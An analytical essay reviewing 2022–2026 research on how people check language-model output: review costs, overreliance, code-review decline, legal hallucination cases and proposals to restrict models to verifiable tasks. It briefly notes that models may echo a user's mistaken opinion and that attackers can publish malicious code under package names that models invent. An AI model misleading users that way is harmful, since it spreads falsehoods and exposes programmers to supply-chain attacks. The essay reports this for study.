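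In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the next, it also had to quote its source and state its confidence in each answer. In the last, it also reread and corrected its work. Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the least confident answers first and stops at a confidence threshold. He chose the threshold using half of the cases, aiming to leave errors in at most 1% of the output, and tested it on the other half.

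| Set-up | Correct answers | Output to review | Combinations that met the 1% limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Quotes sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also rereads and corrects its work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The middle set-up also exceeded the error limit, in 3 of 20 combinations of model and task, although Ahuja writes that only the last one did. The two set-ups differ by a single combination. The 44% is also below 47%, which should be the minimum because Ahuja calculates it for a reviewer who picks the threshold after seeing where the errors are. So part of the apparent saving from self-correction probably comes from letting too many errors through.

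Ahuja's method assigns 100% of the plain set-up's answers for review because, without confidence scores, the reviewer can't tell which to check first. But the reviewer could check a random sample instead. With 3.8% of answers wrong, checking a random 74% and correcting any errors found would leave about 1% of all answers wrong on average. In the simplest task, extracting fixed fields, the models made no errors, and a firm that had established this on a large enough sample could check much less.

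The confidence scores only weakly predicted where the errors were, with an average AUROC of 0.63 in the middle set-up and 0.65 in the last. On summaries of long documents, the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from tasks with few errors. Ahuja also notes that most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so real work may need more review.

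An impressive demonstration is weak evidence that a model is reliable enough for regular use. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 passed a test that required one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for regular use, which requires at least 99% accuracy, the same answers on repeated runs, quotations that appear in the source and informative confidence scores.

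No human reviewers took part. The calculation assumes that a person who looks at a wrong answer will recognise and correct it. That may be too optimistic. One of Ahuja's own answer keys was wrong and marked two models as mistaken when they were right. Every automatic check passed, and he discovered the error only because a result looked implausible.

### Programmers who can't keep up

Software companies usually have a second programmer read each proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and the company kept pace by letting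 more pull requests through without human review.

Changes labelled as written with AI drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The AI-labelled changes may have been more complex in ways the study couldn't measure. But we would also expect approval to take longer if AI moves some of the work from the author to the reviewer.

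The decline in human review didn't obviously damage the product. Changes that programmers later had to undo rose 1.4-fold per developer, while total changes rose 1.8-fold, so the share undone fell by about a fifth. This is mildly reassuring, but somebody has to notice a fault before undoing a change, so the figure doesn't reflect undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

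The same pattern appears in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter, starting in early 2024. As signs of AI use increased, human review became less common and reviewers left fewer comments per line of code. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between contributors. It may therefore be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code.

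Some companies have stopped asking people to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review. Others insist that a person remain responsible for every change. This rule achieves little if the person is too tired or busy to read the code, and *Level Up!* warns that growing workloads can lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

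### Why people keep using tools they distrust

Individuals face similar pressure. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university. All but one used language models, though many distrusted the models or thought using them was harming their own writing and skills.

Viana and colleagues describe a cycle. A student discovers a failure, such as an invented fact, and starts checking the output or stops using the model for that kind of task. The student then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, for example that everyone else is using AI. Another failure starts the cycle again. Viana and colleagues call the checking "invisible labor" because usage logs and common measures of adoption don't record it.

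A tool's popularity is weak evidence that it saves time, since people may use it mainly because they fear falling behind. The study relies on interviews, so it can't show whether the students' checks worked. It does suggest that many people check in response to the last mistake they noticed, which won't protect them against mistakes they never notice.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Experimenters can measure overreliance on a chatbot by planting errors in its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), volunteers did three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible falsehoods. They also had a search engine open on the same screen. The researchers measured overreliance by how much the falsehoods influenced the finished work.

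*The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on the same problem. On average, people who use a language model do about as well as people who use web search, but ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate on questions it had answered incorrectly. In another experiment, people with access to AI checked fewer facts and did worse on medical questions. People who used an AI search tool to compare products tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. Some chatbot users remained confident even though they were often wrong, because the answers "sounded reasonable".

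Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), several studies found that explanations make people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it is right. Measures that make people more sceptical often reduce overreliance without helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts them all. A warning then leads the user to reject 30 answers at random. On average, this removes 6 of the 20 wrong answers but also 24 of the 80 right ones. The user relies on the model less but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since 20% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

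According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a likely reason, which Fok and Weld proposed in 2024, is that most explanations don't give the reader a way to verify the answer. For example, an explanation of why a drug dose is safe can be fluent and wrong, whereas a link to the relevant line of the official dosing table lets a nurse check the dose.

Professionals might do better than the volunteers in these experiments, who risk little by being careless. But some of the lawyers in Charlotin's database cited fake cases that a simple search would have exposed, even though they were risking fines and their reputations.

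### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Even a careful reviewer gains nothing if the review takes too long. A model saves time only if

time to prompt + time to check + time to repair < time to do the work unaided

Suppose a short briefing takes 60 minutes to write by hand. Prompting a model for a draft takes 5 minutes, and the draft contains 20 factual claims. Checking each claim takes 2 minutes, or 40 minutes in total. Four claims turn out to be wrong, and fixing them takes 10 minutes. The total is 55 minutes, which saves 5. If each check took 2 minutes and 15 seconds, using the model would save no time.

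The writer could save much more by checking only half the claims. In the table, a check always finds an error if there is one, and the figures for the random half are averages. In the third row, the model's confidence scores put three of the four errors among the ten least certain claims.

| Claims checked | Prompt | Check | Repair | Total minutes | Saved | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
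| All 20 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 at random | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| The 10 least certain | 5 | 20 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 1 |
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 4 |

Checking a random half saves 30 minutes instead of 5, but leaves two errors in the briefing on average. There is only about a 4% chance that the ten checked claims include all four errors. Some of the time is saved only because the writer doesn't fix the errors that went unnoticed. Checking half saves 25 minutes more than a full check, so it is worthwhile only if each remaining error causes less than 12.5 minutes of lost time on average. That may be true of a note to a colleague, but it is very unlikely to be true of a court filing. In the US cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

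Real reviewers also miss some of the errors in what they check. If E claims are wrong, the reviewer checks a share c of all claims at random and notices a share d of the errors among them, then

errors left = E·(1 − c·d)

If a model's draft contains four errors and a reviewer notices three-quarters of the errors in the text she checks, checking the whole draft leaves one error on average. Checking half leaves 2.5. A person writing unaided for an hour may also make errors, so a fair comparison requires drafts of similar quality. If the writer would have made one error by hand, a full check by this reviewer may be good enough.

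When people skip checking to save time, others often have to deal with the errors. An author who doesn't check the references saves an afternoon, but later readers lose time looking for papers that don't exist. A programmer who submits twice as many changes leaves colleagues to read them. In these cases, people will check less than they should even if they understand the arithmetic.

How much time a model saves once a person has checked its work depends heavily on the task. Copying 200 fees from a fund's documents into a spreadsheet may take hours, but comparing each number with a highlighted passage takes seconds, so a model can save time even if a person checks every entry. Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit is harder to check, because the reviewer has to read the file and weigh the same risks as someone writing the advice from scratch. Ahuja makes the same distinction between extracting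 information and work that depends on judgement.

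## Arguments for limiting use to checked research tasks

Software can't check most claims in ordinary prose, and people who could check them often don't. Some researchers conclude that people should use language models only for tasks where checking is practical. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models don't distinguish fact from fiction.
2. Readers can't see which answers are wrong.
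3. Only some tasks give the user a practical way to check.
4. People should therefore use models only for those tasks.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption, that unchecked answers do more harm than good.

### From suitable tasks to vetted facts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the argument on their blog, AI Snake Oil, in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. They thought models were already useful when a user can easily check the answer, such as a suggested fix for a faulty program, and when truth is irrelevant, as in writing fiction. They also included translation, because many web pages exist in several languages and so the training text provides a source of truth. They were less sure about using models to write new code, since checking it for errors might take longer than writing it by hand.

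Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, propose a narrower limit for science and education. They would have models do what they call "zero-shot translation", in which the user supplies accurate material and the model only converts it into another form. For example, a scientist might have a model turn bullet points into prose, or data into code that draws a graph. In the accompanying press release, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers*, they write that models "should be restricted to protect scientific truth".

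Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate zero-shot translation with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a summary, it wrongly stated that processing personal data requires explicit consent. When they supplied a list of facts from Britain's data protection regulator and asked the model to summarise it, the answer correctly presented consent as one of several legal grounds. The user can also check such an answer against the list. They write that the method "can ensure LLMs tell the truth", but this claim is too strong, since they also admit that some false information still gets through.

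### Careless speech and a duty on developers

The same researchers later proposed making companies responsible too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, define careless speech as an answer to a factual prompt that a reasonable user would take as authoritative and that has at least one of seven faults. The answer may:

- contain a false or invented statement
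- rely on a single viewpoint
- leave out vital context
- give no sign of uncertainty
- cite no sources
- cite sources that it isn't based on
- summarise a source inaccurately

People who favor limiting language models to checked research tasks worry less about obvious fabrications than about small errors that only an expert would notice. Many such errors could gradually damage shared knowledge, and majority accounts of history could crowd out minority ones.

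They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, most of them limited to particular professions or institutions. They therefore propose a legal duty on developers to minimise careless speech, partly by drawing on diverse sources and reporting publicly on how they do so. The most promising precedent they found is a German ruling from 2013. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The court held Google responsible because users expect a real connection between the name and the suggestions, even though these only reflected what other people had searched for. But Google had to act only once someone reported the problem, and the case concerned damage to a reputation, which careless speech usually doesn't cause.

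The definition is probably too broad to enforce. It would count a correct answer without a reference as careless, and Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. A narrower duty to link to sources would be easier to enforce and help users check answers.

### Four positions on models in science

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate among four groups of scientists.

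Schulz and colleagues compare a model to a knowledgeable research assistant, who can do excellent work but makes mistakes. Scientists already have a duty to check information from any source, so they see no need for new rules. They prefer open models that scientists can run themselves, because companies can change commercial ones without notice. They once failed to reproduce their own results, probably because a commercial model had changed.

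Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus argument, and her colleagues Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West regard models as tools that produce plausible text. They expect small programs designed for a specific task to work better in most cases. They accept that models may be adequate for checking grammar, transcribing speech and translating, including into code. In their view, using a model to write first drafts, stand in for human subjects or review papers already violates scientific norms, so they don't ask for new prohibitions. They add that no published study had measured how much effort researchers need to check a model's output, or how accurately they check it.

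Marelli and colleagues expect language models to bring large benefits, for example to scientists who have to write in a second language. They want researchers to disclose how they used a model, take full responsibility for the result and watch for bias towards Western populations. They also want researchers to decide how to verify the output before they start, and to weigh the time this takes against the time saved. They oppose a ban because they expect scientists would then use models secretly.

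Botvinick and Gershman would welcome AI that takes over much scientific work, but they think people should still decide which problems matter and understand the answers. This limit would remain even if models stopped making errors. Schulz and colleagues disagree, and would let a system choose topics, within ethical and legal guidelines, if it had repeatedly chosen fruitful ones.

### Testing the premises

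Probes can read the truth of simple statements from a model's hidden states, so the claim that models don't distinguish fact from fiction is false if taken literally. Some defenders of restriction partly concede this. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2022 that a model asked to judge its own answers did far better than chance. Wachter and colleagues accept that today's models are not fully "unconcerned with truth", because developers try to align their answers with it.

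Defenders of the restriction can replace this claim with a weaker one that has much stronger evidence: models sometimes state falsehoods, and users have no signal that reliably identifies them. A model can represent a falsehood as true. It can also represent the truth and still write something else, as it may when a user states a mistaken opinion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes research arguing that current training and testing methods can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

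The claim that readers can't see errors holds only for some errors. It is most convincing for omissions and slight distortions, the errors that worry Wachter and colleagues most. People often accept plausible falsehoods, but anyone who looks up an invented court case can discover that it doesn't exist. Where readers could find an error but don't look, a lookup tool may help as much as restricting use.

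Whether a task is checkable depends on what the check covers. Code is the standard example of checkable output, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned. (A package is ready-made code that a program can download.) The lowest rate nearly matched that of the best model tested in 2024. Installing an invented package usually fails, which exposes the error. But if an attacker has published malicious code under the invented name, the installation succeeds, and a programmer who checks only that the program runs will miss the problem.

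### Errors in working from supplied text

Language models also make errors when they convert material supplied to them. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered two partners at Quinn Patton, a Maryland law firm, to explain faulty citations in their briefs. According to The Daily Record's *AI hallucinations lead judges to scold Severna Park lawyers* (2026), judges or opposing lawyers flagged false quotations in at least five of the firm's briefs. One partner said that the firm's lawyers wrote the briefs themselves and used AI only for editing. He said that the tool should have used only cases they had found in Westlaw, a legal database, but that it had turned ordinary citations into quotations.

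The firm's own explanation may be incomplete. One opponent alleged that a brief cited nonexistent cases, which adding quotation marks to real citations wouldn't produce. Still, the reported editing error is realistic and can be tedious to find. In The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026), Jackie Schafer, whose company sells checking software, points out that briefs often contain hundreds of citations and that a model may alter a single number in one.

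Other lawyers have checked some details and missed others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) describes a New York case in which the lead lawyer confirmed that the cited decisions were real and relevant, but nobody compared the quotations with the originals. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that a lawyer in another case sent an AI-drafted motion to an associate for fact-checking, but false quotations still got through.

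Language models also make errors when they summarise texts. The software company Vectara tests this by giving models a text to summarise and using another program to detect content that the text doesn't support. The website Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports error rates for March 2026 of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Everyday summaries may contain fewer errors, because Vectara designed the test to challenge the most advanced models. Some of the unsupported content may also be true, if a model added a correct fact from memory. The detector can also make mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers introduce a new detector because existing methods have limitations.

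Questions that go beyond the supplied text are riskier. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for reading a long set of documents correctly, but it invented answers to 30.4% of questions about things that didn't exist. Telling a model not to make things up can help, but sometimes it then gives fewer useful answers. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5-mini's high score under such an instruction hid how often it refused to answer.

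*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested document editing in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. The researchers had a model make a change and then reverse it in a separate session. For example, the model split an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original, so the researchers didn't need an answer key. Each run had ten such pairs of edits in a row. The table shows how much of the original survived, and how many runs lost at least 10 percentage points in a single pair.

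| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

A few large failures caused about 80% of the damage, so several flawless edits are weak evidence that the next will be flawless. Python code was an exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

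Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend zero-shot translation with a person checking each conversion, so the scores after 20 edits overstate its risk. The loss of 3% to 6% after two edits is more relevant. Newer models may also do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on the 20-edit test in 16 months. Even a small loss, however, could include the most important figure. Conversion is a suitable task because the user can compare the result with the source, but this protects only users who do so.

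### Objections to the restriction

Many errors are cheap. An unchecked answer is worth using if

chance of an error × cost of an error < benefit of the answer

Suppose a model's recipe saves ten minutes of searching, and one recipe in twenty is bad enough to waste an hour. The expected loss is three minutes, so asking the model is worthwhile. Saving ten minutes wouldn't justify the same chance of a wrong drug dose. Mittelstadt and colleagues limit their advice to tasks "where the truth matters", but don't specify how much it has to matter. Defenders of the limit can reply that users rarely know the chance of an error, and that errors that do little harm to each user may still do collective harm.

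Many chatbots now search the web and cite sources, which lets users check far more answers than they could in 2022. But a link helps only if the source supports the claim. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson had been indicted, though he never had been. The chatbot invented a scandal and linked to a real Financial Times article about Johnson's and Donald Trump's troubles. The benchmark HalluHard remains difficult for leading models even with web search. In conversations that require citations, 3% to 20% of incorrect references reappeared in later answers.

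Allowing models only to convert vetted material would also prevent people from using them to discover anything new. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts address open problems, so no vetted source contained the solutions. A proof checker has confirmed some of the results. Requiring people to check the output would allow this work, so it is a better rule than restricting the input, at least in fields with a strong check such as formal proof.

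Such a limit is hard to enforce, because a finished text usually doesn't reveal how the writer used a model or whether anyone checked the model's output. A judge warned a partner at Quinn Patton about fabricated material in October 2025, and the firm filed several more faulty briefs over the next five months. A limit on use will therefore work mainly as advice, or as a rule in organisations that control which tools their staff can use.

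### Correct answers and narrower understanding

AI tools may harm research even when their answers are correct. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that these tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may also concentrate on questions that suit the tools and mistake these for the only ones worth asking.

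Suppose ten laboratories study why teenagers sleep badly, and all ask the same model for a hypothesis. The model suggests phone use, and each laboratory confirms the effect in a careful experiment. Every result is correct, but nobody has studied noise or school starting times. Checking the results one by one wouldn't reveal this gap.

Bender, Bergstrom and West have a similar worry about many scientists relying on one or a few models. The concern is plausible, but testing it would require comparing whole fields over several years. It also applies to other dominant tools, such as a popular statistical method. It is a better argument for keeping some research independent of models than for restricting all research to checked tasks.

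### Moral advice under the restriction

The restriction would rule out asking a model for a moral verdict and simply accepting it. A user can check the facts and logic of moral advice, but no outside evidence can confirm the basic principle it rests on. Dana, whose friend Tom is drinking again, could still supply the facts and a principle she accepts, and ask a model to draft a letter to Tom's wife. She could also ask for the best arguments on each side and judge them herself. An answer that presented only one side of an established debate could count as careless speech by the standard of Wachter and colleagues.

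Botvinick and Gershman write about the values that guide science, but their argument also applies to moral advice. They distinguish a system that matches people's current values from one that governs how those values change, and they want people to control the change. On this view, even a model that agreed perfectly with present opinion shouldn't have the final say.

One objection is that people take advice from friends whose principles are equally impossible to verify. Dana can hold her friends to account, though, which gives her some reason to treat them differently from a model. But a strict ban would most hurt people who have nobody else to ask. It seems more reasonable to let Dana ask a model for a verdict if she treats it as an opinion and tests the reasons for it.

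### What journals and courts require

Journals and courts mostly hold people responsible for the finished work instead of limiting models to certain tasks. Binz and colleagues report that by January 2025, journals including Science, Nature and PNAS had policies limiting the role of models. Scientists generally agreed that a model can't be an author because nobody can hold it accountable. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited using models in peer review, where the main legal concern is confidentiality.

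Most courts don't ban AI drafting, The Daily Record reports. In a 2025 dispute over a marital settlement, a Maryland appeals court held that using AI is "not inherently improper" but that failing to verify its output is "unquestionably improper" (Legal AI Governance, *Mezu v. Mezu*). The court referred the lawyer to the state's Attorney Grievance Commission (JD Supra, *Maryland Joins the AI Hallucination Party*, 2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that a law clerk in a Maryland case had used ChatGPT to check a brief's citations.

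Lawyers had a duty to verify their work before chatbots existed. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, cites Rule 11(b)(2) of the federal civil rules, which requires lawyers to check a filing before they sign it. Breaking such rules can be expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that a firm that submitted invented quotations must pay its opponent.

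These rules are more permissive than zero-shot translation. A lawyer may ask a model to suggest cases from memory as long as she verifies them before filing. They also cover errors from editing, which a list of safe tasks might overlook. Their main weakness is that penalties come only after someone finds an error. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for one, but when a person at home asks a chatbot about a medicine, nobody else checks the answer. A duty on developers to provide sources and mark uncertainty would help that person more.
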